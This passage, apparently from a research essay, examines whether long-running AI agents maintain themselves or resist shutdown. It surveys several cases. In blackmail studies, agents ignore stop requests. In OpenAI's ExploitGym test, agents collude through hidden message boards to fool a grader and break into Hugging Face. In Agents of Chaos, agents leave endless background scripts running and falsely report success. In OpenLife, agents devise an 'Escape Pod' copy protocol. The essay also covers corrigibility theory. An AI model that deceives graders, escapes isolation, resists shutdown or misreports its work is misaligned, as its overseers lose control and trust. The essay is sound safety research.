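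The researchers think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as it predicts an AI in that story would. Two results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. The blackmail rate also fell from 65 to 19 per cent when the researchers trained models on documents about Claude's intended values and on fictional stories, none about blackmail, in which AIs behave well.

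Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the AI advised a user about the user's own dilemma achieved about the same rate with far less text.

According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the original test. A good score on this test does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations unlike the training scenarios it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models. *Agentic Misalignment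 in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in leading models, including sabotaged code and help with fraud, but none of them is about staying in operation.

Two other designs could separate a model's loyalty to its task from loyalty to itself. One asks a model twice whether to replace a piece of software, casting the model once as the old program and once as the new one. A model that judged only on merit should give the same answer both times. *Quantifying self-preservation bias in large language models* (Migliarini and colleagues, 2026), cited by Biyani and colleagues, uses role-swapped decisions of this kind.

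The other approach is to threaten a different model. Potter, Crispino and colleagues at Berkeley use this approach in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). If an agent protected a model that contributed nothing to its task, the task could not be its reason, and imitation would be a likelier explanation. But if the other model did half of the agent's work, protecting it would be ordinary maintenance.

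### How the explanations compare

Ambiguous instructions explain failures in the quiz better than failures in the programming records. In the quiz, a clearer instruction raised Gemini's compliance from 7 to 100 per cent. But in the SWE-chat tests, which used programming records, Qwen failed to obey "Stop now, please. Do not continue with the task" 18 per cent of the time, though that instruction is hard to misunderstand. Of all failures on SWE-chat, 61 per cent came after the harness had confirmed that the request was genuine.

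Reasoning from the task is consistent with the effect of cancelling the work, and with the compliance of all three models once the quiz was over. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) provides further evidence for this explanation. It measured how often the small model Qwen3-8B made risky choices when its survival was threatened. Stressing the importance of the model's mission raised the rate from 8 to 46 per cent, while stressing the model's own value raised it only to 15 per cent. But the mission prompt also told the model that it would "become nothing" once it was shut down, so the mission may not account for the whole difference. Reasoning from the task also can't explain the attacks by agents that had no task. Nor can it explain blackmail to prevent replacement by a model with the same priorities, unless the models didn't believe what they read about those priorities.

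A habit of finishing tasks would explain why some agents carry on without comment. Such cases made up half of the failures on SWE-bench, and 77 per cent of those in the runs without a signature check. Failures on SWE-bench also became more common towards the end of a record, rising from 0.3 to 1.2 per cent, as they would if agents were less likely to stop when a job was nearly complete. On Terminal-Bench, failures peaked in the middle and then fell. Kutasov and colleagues found that misbehaviour in their tests declined during reinforcement learning, when a habit of finishing would presumably form, which is evidence against the habit as a cause of blackmail. However, they studied only Claude models, and other companies reward different things.

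Imitation best explains the most dramatic results. The blackmail and the attacks occurred in scenes that resemble fiction, and changing the AI's name, the stories it had read or a single sentence about the setting changed how it behaved. There is much less reason to expect such imitation from an agent sorting supplier emails. That agent might copy careful engineers instead.

The blackmail rates are therefore probably a poor guide for the bicycle firm. The few hundred agents that cited unfinished work as a reason to ignore a stop request are a better one. They suggest that agents do reason this way from their tasks, although in today's models a clear and verifiable request to stop nearly always overrides that reasoning. No one has tested whether the same reasoning also leads agents to maintain themselves when they haven't been asked to stop.

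### What a real workload would add

These experiments are much shorter and simpler than the work that companies now sell agents to do.

| Experiment | Length | Work at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | Up to 1,000 simulated steps | None, or one errand |
| Szeider | Ten cycles | Projects the agent chose |
| Palisade; Rajamanoharan and Nanda | One quiz | One set of problems |
| Anthropic | One working day, in fiction | One assigned goal, or none |
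| Biyani and colleagues | One or two replies within a longer record | One programming task |

None of these experiments gives an agent jobs that depend on one another, and none lasts for weeks, so an agent can't learn from a failed Friday report that it needs a better alarm. The resource limits are also made up. The energy on the grid is a number in a prompt, and Biyani and colleagues warn the agent about a budget that doesn't exist.

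None of these experiments varied the number of open tasks, which is the most serious omission. If the portfolio argument is right, an agent with ten linked jobs should resist shutdown more than an agent with one, unless another agent is ready to take over. The method in *ShutdownMod* could test this fairly easily, because it works on any recorded session. Researchers would need records from agents with long task lists, and could tell half of the models that a replacement was ready. If an agent resists only because it has a habit of finishing tasks, being told about a replacement should not change its behavior.

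Even that would measure only how agents respond to a request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant. An agent would also score as fully compliant if it had quietly added a second alarm the night before and stopped as soon as its owner told it to, even though the alarm would start it again at three in the morning.

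## What have long-running agents done in practice?

Agents that run for days have often started things that kept going, but seldom to keep themselves running. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), one detailed study of this, describes six agents that twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to trick, overload and confuse. The agents ran round the clock on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine, with access to email and a shared chat server. They could edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Four used the open model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

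### Processes with no end

A researcher asked one of the agents, Ash, to keep checking its file system until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found nothing new and stopped. The researcher then asked it to write the time of each check into a file and to watch whether the file went out of date. That job had no natural end. Ash handed it to two background scripts that would loop for ever, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and announced that the set-up was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash replied that they would waste resources and be hard to shut down. It left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

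In another test, the researcher told Ash and an agent called Flux to answer each other's messages and to add a follow-up question each time. The exchange went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for Ash's messages. Even at the price Anthropic charges for text written by Opus 5.5, 60,000 tokens would cost $1.20, so an owner probably wouldn't notice the conversation on a bill.

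These processes don't count even as assigned upkeep, because they kept a job running rather than an agent. Ash's scripts would have kept updating the file even if the owner had switched off Ash's model. During their nine-day conversation, Ash and Flux also designed a protocol for coordinating agents and wrote it up as a reusable skill, although the researcher had only told them to keep talking.

Agents can also easily appear persistent when they are not. Shapira and colleagues designed these tests after an earlier scare, in which two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange and their owner took Flux down in a panic. A user had in fact been stepping in every few messages to make them write more.

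### Who maintained whom

OpenClaw's harness gives an agent good opportunities to do upkeep without being asked. It wakes the agent every half hour to go through a checklist, and the agent can add items to the checklist or schedule jobs. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents rarely did either and instead asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Part of the reason may be that scheduled jobs often failed to start until the researchers upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February. But even after the upgrade, the researchers did not see an agent plan its own work in this way unless someone had explicitly told it to.

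This is better evidence against spontaneous self-maintenance than anything in the shutdown experiments, because the agents had the means to maintain themselves and two weeks to use them. But they had few open tasks, since people started most of what they did, and an agent has little work to protect while it waits for its next request.

Some of the agents damaged their own ability to operate. A researcher emailed a secret to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its local email set-up and lost access to its mail. The message was still on the email provider's server. Two other agents agreed to keep a record of every conversation with a researcher, who then sent large attachments until the email server stopped working. Neither agent warned its owner that storage was filling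 up.

Ash did protect one part of itself. A researcher complained that Ash had named people in a public post without their consent, and said each remedy Ash offered was too little. Ash removed the names from its memory file, agreed to leave the server and refused to respond to other users. It had also offered to delete the whole file, but it withdrew that offer and later said that it would not "cease existing as a coherent agent" in return for forgiveness. Shapira and colleagues conclude that Ash treated its presence on the server as negotiable, but not the continuity of its identity.

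An agent that valued its own continuation might well behave like this, since its files are the part of it that lasts. But the memory file also held records that Ash needed to work for its owner, and a good assistant would refuse to destroy them for a stranger. Ash's wording could also have come from fiction. When the owner said that Ash did not have to leave, it immediately dropped its plan to go. A deletion request from the owner would have been a better test.

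People did most of the upkeep. The agents in the study often got stuck while setting themselves up, and the researchers had to install missing software by hand. When talking to an agent didn't solve the problem, they ran an ordinary coding agent on its machine, which usually worked better. There were exceptions, such as one agent that set up an email service by researching providers and correcting its own mistakes over several hours.

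Cheng (2026) describes a similar experience from the user's side in *I Hired an AI to Do My Chores*. Cheng, an editor at the online publication Every, installed OpenClaw hoping it would take over chores such as keeping his online storage below its limit and changing leaked passwords, but he ended up maintaining the agent instead. Recurring chores like these should give an agent a reason to look after itself, but an agent that keeps breaking down can't act on it.

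### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, by contrast, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with large enough budgets to run for several days, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

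METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of what the agents were trying to do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view.

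Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be exploited in the way the test requires. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, found each other's messages and began working together to fool the program they believed would mark them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the marking worked. They already knew how to produce the right answers, but thought the program would also check how they had got them. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting those answers.

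According to METR's August report, many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. A few held back for ethical reasons, but most carried on. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the test. Fortune (2026) went further in July and reported that the AI did not know it was hacking, which METR's evidence makes hard to believe. The article quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

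Staying in operation was not a prominent motive for the agents. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons given by the 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, in the hour when most agents joined. An agent could have more than one reason. The model labelled 97 agents as interested in the marking program, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, 66 in shared infrastructure or access keys, and 21 in helping other agents. The 66 show how readily a stuck agent will gather resources that might be useful later. None of the labels concerned the agent's own survival, although METR had no time to check the labelling carefully.

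### Unasked upkeep among the agents

The same agents did a good deal of upkeep that nobody at OpenAI had asked for. The system occasionally reset the containers they worked in, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased what it had done since. Its messages to other agents survived, so the message board could serve as saved state, and agents seem to have begun using it that way.

| What agents did | What it kept going |
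|---|---|
| Copied their notes to the board | Their own work, through resets |
| Set up programs to log when resets happened | Partly their own work, though they also hoped to use resets to cheat |
| Agreed, in one pair, to restore each other's files | A plan that a crash would otherwise have ruined |
| Made personal mailboxes when the main list grew too long | The message board |
| Signed messages cryptographically after a mix-up over names | Trust in instructions on the board |

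Copying notes to survive a reset fully counts as upkeep that nobody asked for, and the portfolio argument predicts it for agents with long jobs and unreliable saved state. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had shorter jobs and better storage, and they did almost no such upkeep. But the two groups also differed in their models and training, so the comparison can't show that the jobs caused the difference.

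Most of the upkeep in the table served the group rather than any one agent, which is a gap in the argument because it starts from an agent's own tasks. METR saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing, and agents often shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores. Training may explain this. An OpenAI researcher told METR that these agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents almost as instructions.

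### Giving up a run

Some agents also took risks that were likely to end their own runs. To test a trick, an agent might have to disable the program it was supposed to attack, and it could not get that program back if the trick failed. Agents that coordinated the work looked for volunteers, often among those with little budget left. One told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", a video game term for permanent death, and the volunteer went ahead. Another agent crashed permanently while testing whether it could cause a reset, and the others warned each other not to repeat the experiment.

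The agents gave up less in these decisions than their language suggests, although the decisions look like the opposite of self-preservation. Many volunteers had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have, and believed the marker would fail them for it. When others asked an agent with a very large budget left to end its run early, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." If it was going to fail anyway, its remaining budget was worth more to the others than to itself.

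Agents that still had something to lose were sometimes much less willing. One had planned a risky experiment on the marking program, but estimated that it had a better than 90 per cent chance of passing without the experiment and a more than 10 per cent chance of failing because of it. It removed its script minutes before submitting. Another promised to disable its target program and then tried to put this off for two hours. It wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its budget, and agreed only after another agent pressed it to keep its word.

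Most of these agents were probably trying to preserve the chance of passing the test, first their own and then other agents'. Running was useful to them only as a way to pass, and submitting an answer ended the run even if the agent succeeded. Several left behind programs that would report on the marking process after they had stopped, and one of these agents noted that it would never see the result. The bicycle firm's agent would have more reason to keep itself running, because its work has no end date.

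The clearest case is a handover by the agent that started the message board. It had little budget left when a newcomer arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. It sent the newcomer its notes because the newcomer could "take over research", and the newcomer went on to organise hundreds of agents. If the first agent had held its own continuation as a final goal, it should instead have tried to get some of the newcomer's budget.

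### After the agents lost access

At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks something outside the agents stopped them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. In the reactions METR quotes, one agent considered creating new access keys but decided to wait, another guessed that the service was overloaded and also waited, and a third told the others that its key no longer worked.

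Intrusions into OpenAI's own systems continued after that date. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July and began to contain it the next day. The same agents may not have been active for the whole week, since METR attributes some of the later messages to a new set of agents that rediscovered the board and copied its system of signatures.

The practice of using message boards had already outlasted an earlier group of agents. Starting in May, agents in training left each other notes in a software store that OpenAI had provided for installing packages. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July and erased all the messages, but by 8 July new agents had built another board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model behind most of the activity had been trained while the earlier boards existed. The model may have learned during that training to look for other agents, or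 the agents may have invented the board again, as they seem to have invented mailboxes twice within five hours. If training did pass on the habit, it lasted without any agent trying to survive.

Hyperdimensional, a newsletter that covers AI policy, points out that agents aiming to survive a shutdown would rationally copy their weights or try to get replacement compute, and these agents did neither. They did break into a cloud machine that someone else was renting, but they used it to run scripts and reach the internet, while their models stayed on OpenAI's hardware. Alibaba's ROME took compute more directly by diverting processors to mining.

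The absence of any escape is only weak evidence against the agents having their own continuation as a final goal. The agents that vanished on 12 July apparently had no warning, so they had no reason to prepare. METR's investigation also stopped at 13 July and did not cover the intrusions into OpenAI's systems, where copying a model might have been easiest.

### Why long jobs still go wrong

The Hugging Face agents could call on hundreds of others when they got stuck. An agent working alone has no such help, and models' performance still drops more than people's as tasks get longer. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post by a researcher who has worked at METR, suggests several reasons. Long tasks are often less well defined, so they need more judgement, and they may require specialised knowledge that the model lacks. Each extra step is another chance to make a mistake, and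 a model that has made mistakes may keep making them because the earlier ones are in its context window. Very long runs are also unlike most of its training. Finally, models are poor at managing time and resources, and often persist with a failing approach.

The post warns against assuming a constant risk of failure, because the measured failure rate falls as a task goes on. The difference between a constant and a falling rate becomes large over several weeks. Suppose that half of all agents fail in their first week. If half of the survivors failed in each later week, only 0.4 per cent would still be working after eight weeks, compared with 24 per cent if a tenth of the survivors failed in each later week.

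The failure rate can fall even if no individual agent becomes more reliable. Agents with badly defined jobs or faulty harnesses may fail early, leaving those that had easier conditions from the start. An owner whose agent has worked well for two months has good reason to trust it with the same job, but less reason to trust it with a new one.

An agent that often breaks down has more to gain from upkeep, but it is also more likely to do the upkeep badly. Suppose an agent has ten tasks, and half an hour of upkeep a week prevents an expected loss of 1.6 hours, for a net gain of 1.1 hours. If the agent sometimes breaks its own harness during upkeep and loses 40 hours of work, it should leave the harness alone once this happens more than about once in 36 attempts (1.1 / 40 = 2.75 per cent), because the expected loss then exceeds the gain.

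An agent can take that advice only if it knows how often it makes mistakes, and the evidence suggests that agents often don't. Shapira and colleagues describe several agents that reported success when the job was not done. The agents at OpenAI announced incorrect patterns in the timing of resets, and one persuaded others to speed up their plans because of a wave that never came. Agents that lack the skill to maintain themselves can therefore still try, but some of their attempts will fail.

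An unreliable agent is more likely to fail at upkeep that takes many steps. To earn an income, rent a server and move its files there, an agent has to get many steps right, and one mistake may be enough to stop it. But adding an alarm takes only one command. Once Ash had started its two scripts, they needed nothing further from the model, so the model's unreliability could no longer stop them.

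## Does self-maintenance have to be designed in?

An agent can add an alarm with one command, but the OpenClaw agents that researchers watched for two weeks almost never did unless somebody told them to. One explanation is that software has no drive to survive, so an agent will maintain itself only if a developer designs it to. People who doubt the portfolio argument also claim that useful work doesn't need a lasting agent, that hosting platforms already do the upkeep, and that an AI agent has no stable self to maintain.

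### Software never had to survive

A Human Progress essay argues that fears about self-preserving AI come from treating software like an animal. Natural selection gave animals goals that persist across situations, and nearly all of those goals require the animal to be alive. A chess program has a goal only in a loose sense, and only for one game or even one move. No chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate, although the chess robot Omohundro describes would.

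The essay compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, because people decide which systems to keep and favour obedient ones. It expects a robust drive to survive only if AI systems compete and reproduce without supervision, and suggests banning systems that copy themselves.

The psychologist Peter Marshall reaches a similar conclusion from biology. In an essay for The Conversation, summarised by the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, he compares an AI model that disables a shutdown script with a rabbit running from a fox. Both actions help something to continue, but the rabbit is also rebuilding itself all the time, even when there is no fox. For example, its gut lining absorbs food, which its body uses to renew the lining every few days. Marshall distinguishes staying on from staying alive because an AI system doesn't produce the infrastructure it runs on.

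The chess program is a counterexample to the claim that anything with a goal will protect itself. It doesn't protect itself because it searches only moves on the board, and nothing on the board represents the computer's power supply. The bicycle firm's agent, by contrast, can access the files and schedules it runs on, and it can read in a log that the invoices went wrong because it stopped. It doesn't need a built-in drive to preserve itself in order to fix that, just as couriers didn't need to evolve a concern for tyre pressure to check their tyres when they have parcels to deliver.

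Marshall accepts much of this. He allows that staying on can help an AI finish a task, even if nobody has told it to resist shutdown. He was replying to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had called survival the most fundamental goal of any agent, according to Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* Marshall points out that natural selection works over generations and doesn't instruct an individual rabbit to stay alive. If so, we can't infer what an individual agent will do from its lack of an evolutionary past either.

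Human attitudes to death can also reach a model through its training text. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) says that stories of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. But models learn from those stories, and Anthropic's researchers now think this explains much of Claude's blackmail. Human Progress also treats the blackmail as role-play prompted by a melodramatic scenario, yet advises against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

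The objection therefore counts against the assumption that a will to survive comes with intelligence. It also makes an agent less likely to have its own continuation as a final goal, since it would have to acquire that goal in some other way. But the objection does little to rule out an agent that repairs its schedule because the invoices depend on it.

### Does useful work need a lasting agent?

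Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large collection of services could provide the benefits of very advanced AI without lasting agents. Each service would do a bounded task with limited resources and then finish. He said even the work of developing better AI could be divided this way.

At the bicycle firm, one service would send the invoices on the first of the month and then stop. Another would answer a single email. An ordinary scheduling program would start each of them. The firm would still have an open-ended workload, but no AI system would, and none of the services would have a reason to make sure it was started again.

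Some recent agents work a little like this. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes AgenticSTS, an agent that plays a card game in which one playthrough takes hundreds of decisions. The agent never sees a log of its past moves. For every decision, its harness builds a new prompt from five stores of information, including the rules, summaries of earlier games and a library of tactics.

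Short sessions have practical advantages. In *One unbroken Claude, or a thousand glued together?*, datawitch (2026) writes that some agents designed for continuity use about half their context window for memories of past events. This can leave too little room for a large job. datawitch also thinks code review works best when the reviewer hasn't seen the reasoning of the agent that wrote the code. Separate sessions can also have separate permissions, so that the agent that writes a change can't release it to customers.

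The main doubt about Drexler's proposal is whether short-lived services can do enough of the valuable work. Someone with no memory of yesterday would be a poor office manager, however clever. AgenticSTS won three games out of ten with no stored memory and six out of ten with its library of tactics. With so few games, that difference could easily be luck. But the agent reached difficulty levels six to eight only when it could learn between games. When it couldn't, it got no further than levels two to four.

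AgenticSTS can work without one long context, but it seems to do much better with a lasting record. So even an agent that starts afresh for every decision can have a reason to maintain its files.

Someone or something also has to coordinate the services. For example, when a supplier raises a price, the website has to change before the next invoice goes out. If the owner or a simple program keeps track of this, the system may have no lasting agent. But if a language model does it using a list of all unfinished tasks, then the coordinator has the task portfolio and the argument applies to it.

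Splitting up an agent may also make it work less well. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* considers putting abilities such as situational awareness and the capacity to act into separate systems. It predicts that arbitrary combinations of such systems would perform worse than parts developed together, though how much worse is hard to say.

Drexler's proposal seems right for much of the bicycle firm's work, because most invoices and emails are bounded tasks. It shows that people can avoid building an agent with an endless workload, but not that they will. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell lasting agents because customers find it convenient to hand over a whole job instead of dividing it up themselves.

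### What the platform leaves undone

An agent on a good platform doesn't need to maintain itself, much as an office worker doesn't need to repair the building's wiring. Scale, which sells software for running agents, writes in *Foundations of Agency for the Agentic Era* that it wants them to "survive crashes, and pick up where they left off". If an agent loses only a few minutes' work in each interruption because of the platform, it has little reason to do its own upkeep, even with ten open tasks. The platform will probably also do the upkeep better than the agent, which might break its own harness.

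A platform built to recover from crashes won't necessarily renew an expired password, top up a budget or correct a mistake that the agent keeps copying into its notes. Suppose the platform reduces the chance of an interruption from 5 to 0.5 per cent a week. Half an hour of weekly upkeep that prevented the rest would save time only if an interruption lost more than 100 hours of work (0.5 hours / 0.005). That is a lot of work for a small firm, though an expired password could stop every job for weeks if nobody noticed.

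A platform can also destroy work while doing what its designers intended, as OpenAI's did when it reset the containers in its security test. If the platform had saved the agents' state better, they would have had no reason to copy their notes elsewhere.

Developers can explicitly assign some of the remaining upkeep to the agent. Scale gives the example of an agent that predicts a budget overrun, proposes a cheaper way to buy computing capacity and lets a person approve it with one click. The bicycle firm's agent could handle its own token bill the same way. It would then have a permitted response to a shortage of money, and its owner could more easily notice if it tried something else.

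Good hosting can therefore make most everyday upkeep pointless, but it can't and shouldn't protect an agent's work from an owner who decides to close the account.

### Which self would an agent maintain?

*The Pando Problem* argues that individuality in AI systems is at least as strange as it is in Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that grow from one root system. You can cut down one trunk without felling the others, but in another sense the grove is a single organism. When people say that an AI wants to preserve itself, "itself" could mean one conversation, the weights that thousands of conversations share, a family of models, or a character that could move to different weights.

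Lawyers have the same difficulty. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that a court needs to know which AI caused a harm before it can hold anyone accountable, yet a "single" agent often consists of several instances that use different models.

For the bicycle firm's agent, each possible answer makes a different event count as its end.

| What "the agent" might be | What would end it | Could the work continue? |
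|---|---|---|
| One session | The context window closes | Yes, from the notes |
| The notes and saved state | Someone deletes the files | Yes, but with a lot of repetition |
| The model's weights | The developer retires the model | Yes, on another model |
| A role or character | Someone rewrites the standing instructions | Yes, perhaps in a different style |
| The job itself | The owner no longer wants it done | No |

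*The Pando Problem* recommends asking whether a conclusion about AI safety would still hold if there were no stable self. The portfolio argument still holds, but its conclusion changes. An agent that acts for its tasks has a reason to protect whatever they need, usually the notes, access keys and schedule, without having to decide what it is. If a new model can take over all of these and do the work equally well, the agent has no task-based reason to object to being replaced.

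In that case the argument gives the agent a reason to protect its work, but not itself. That is somewhat reassuring if the owner wants to upgrade the model, but much less so if the owner wants the work to stop. Suppose the firm decides to stop chasing late payers because it is losing customers. An agent concerned only with unpaid invoices could accept its own shutdown and still leave behind a script that sends reminders every Monday.

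In *Compound Agents Agenda*, posted in November 2026, Gorbachev accepts that agents will tend towards self-preservation. But Gorbachev notes that while capabilities lie mostly in the weights, it is far from clear what makes up the self of an agent built on them.

According to datawitch, Claude models eventually bring up continuity when asked what they want, and usually identify themselves with their context window plus their weights. These conversations were about the models' wishes, so they are weak evidence of what an agent would protect while doing a task such as bookkeeping.

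People may also lead agents to develop a self by expecting them to have one. *Do not tile the lightcone with your confused ontology* warns that human ideas about AI identity can become self-fulfilling, because models learn to behave as those ideas describe. A developer who gives an agent a name, a life story and a file called "soul" gives it something definite to preserve. A legal system that registered agents as lasting individuals might have the same effect.

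Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent linked tasks and enough storage to back up only one thing, such as its notes or its character file, then telling it that another model will take over tomorrow. An agent concerned with its tasks should save whatever its successor needs. One that saved its character file when the notes were more useful would show some attachment to a particular self.

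### OpenLife: an attempt to design it in

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes the first twelve weeks of six agents, called sami, liv, nyx, uro, me and ne, that have been running on the open internet since March 2026. The agents are organised around their own persistence instead of an assigned job. They used several different models and a modified version of OpenClaw.

The researchers had to change a good deal. OpenClaw's standard instructions described the agent as a personal assistant and included the rule "do not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April the researchers deleted that rule and told the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world. They also changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other" in the records that the agents read. They gave the agents lasting memory and programs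 that suggested things to do, and treated running out of money as death.

Activity not prompted by a recent message rose steeply after the instructions changed. But no agent earned enough to keep running before its $600 starting balance ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept the agents running with an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger paid $5, a third of a day's allowance, for a book of sami's essays. This was the project's first income from work the agents had chosen themselves.

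People did much of the practical upkeep, such as opening accounts, repairing failures and making changes the agents requested. When an early agent was waking every five minutes overnight and spending most of its daily budget on going back to sleep, the researchers lengthened the interval. They later let agents set the interval themselves. After the change, the agent chose the name sami and rewrote its identity file as a message to the next self that would wake up.

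The agents made some attempts to look after one another. They devised a scheme for confirming each other's identity with signatures, and an "Escape Pod" protocol under which an encrypted copy of an agent could move elsewhere once the others agreed that its host had died. Masumori and colleagues describe no agent that moved this way, and they report no attempts so far to seize resources or escape containment.

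They argue that current models may already have a latent disposition towards self-maintenance but lack an environment in which to act on it. As evidence they cite the earlier experiments in which agents attacked each other for energy or blackmailed an executive. OpenLife provided such an environment, but its results give the idea only limited support. The agents were much worse at finding and solving problems that would help them persist than at solving problems that people gave them. One agent used its budget to compose more than a thousand pieces of music, which suggests that running out of money was not its main concern.

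The experiment also cannot show whether the disposition came from the models. The researchers deleted the rule against self-preservation and introduced the new identity at about the same time, then made other changes soon afterwards. They also did not hide the purpose of the project from the agents. They acknowledge these problems. A cleaner test would delete only the rule, leave the agent as an office assistant and give it ordinary tasks.

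OpenLife does show, however, that an agent that never tries to preserve itself may be following a default instruction not to. If the OpenClaw agents in the two-week study had the same instruction, it could help explain why they did so little upkeep without being asked, and their inactivity would be weaker evidence of how agents behave without it.

### Does willingness to stop have to be designed in?

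An agent that chooses whatever is best for its tasks would need some further reason to stop on request. People who say that self-maintenance needs special design usually assume that an agent will let anyone switch it off unless it is built to do otherwise, which is true of a program that takes no account of whether it is running.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked how to give an agent a goal so that it does useful work, shuts down when someone presses a button, and tries neither to prevent the press nor to cause it. They also wanted the agent to pass this behaviour on to any agents it creates.

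It is hard to reward an agent for shutting down without giving it a reason to prevent or provoke the shutdown. Suppose the agent expects to earn 40 points by sending invoices until the end of the month. If shutting down on request earns it 10 points, it has a reason to stop the owner from pressing the button. If shutting down earns 60 points, it has a reason to provoke the owner into pressing it, perhaps by sending absurd invoices. Only a reward of exactly 40 leaves it with no reason to interfere, and the right number changes as the work progresses.

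One proposed fix continually adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues found that such an agent has no reason to keep the button working. If the button's wire were in the way, the agent might cut it to save a minute. It would also have no reason to make its helpers obey the button. None of the proposals the researchers considered met all their requirements.

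The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved three theorems about the difficulty, suggesting that agents that meet some ordinary-looking conditions of rational choice will often try to prevent or cause the button being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. He proposes dropping the condition that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or values them exactly equally.

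This condition causes trouble. Suppose an agent values two outcomes equally: stopping on Friday with 10 invoices sent, and running all month with 40 sent. It would rather stop on Friday with 11 sent than with 10, so to be consistent it must also prefer stopping on Friday with 11 to running all month with 40. The extra invoice gives it a reason to get itself switched off. If it could send only 9 by Friday, it would have a reason to stay on instead.

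Thornley proposes that an agent should have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would prefer processing 11 invoices by Friday to 10 by Friday, and 41 by the end of the month to 40. It would have no preference between stopping on Friday and running all month, even if one option included an extra invoice. People sometimes feel this way about two very different careers, and a small pay rise in one doesn't make them prefer it. In early experiments, researchers trained simple agents to choose this way in small grid worlds, which are much simpler than running a back office.

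One of the theorems shows that the more weight an agent gives to the future, the more it will give up now to control the button. Suppose the agent sends ten invoices a week. If it gives each week half the weight of the one before, all its invoices after this week are together worth ten sent now. If it gives each week 99 per cent of the weight of the one before, they are worth 990. The patience that makes an agent good at long jobs can therefore make it willing to give up more now to stay on.

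These results concern idealised agents with consistent preferences, and a language model need not behave like one. Current models nearly always complied with the stop requests researchers sent during programming work. Training and clear instructions therefore make models willing to stop fairly reliably, even though no one has solved the theoretical problem. But this willingness is also designed in, since developers trained the models to follow instructions and companies wrote the rules about when to stop.

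Developers could also train for the wrong kind of compliance. People on *1a3orn's shortform* discussed a letter in which Claude firmly refused to let anyone change its values. One called this very incorrigible. Another replied that an open objection seemed fairly good, and that it would be worse for the model to go along with the training to preserve itself, especially without saying so. If developers trained models never to object, they might lose a useful warning and still not know why the models complied.

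An agent can come to maintain itself without being asked to and without anyone giving it a goal of survival. It only needs tasks that will still matter next week, tools that can access its own harness, and no stronger disposition against using those tools for upkeep. Developers supply the tasks and tools for ordinary commercial reasons, so self-maintenance can be a side effect of their design.

### What ordinary design choices can remove

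An owner doesn't need a theorem to weaken the argument, because it depends on several premises and ordinary settings can remove some of them.

| Choice | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| An end date for the whole job | Any concern with results after that date | A reason to seek renewal |
| A new session for each task, started by a schedule the agent can't edit | Most of the link between the agent's own running and later results | Whatever coordinates the tasks |
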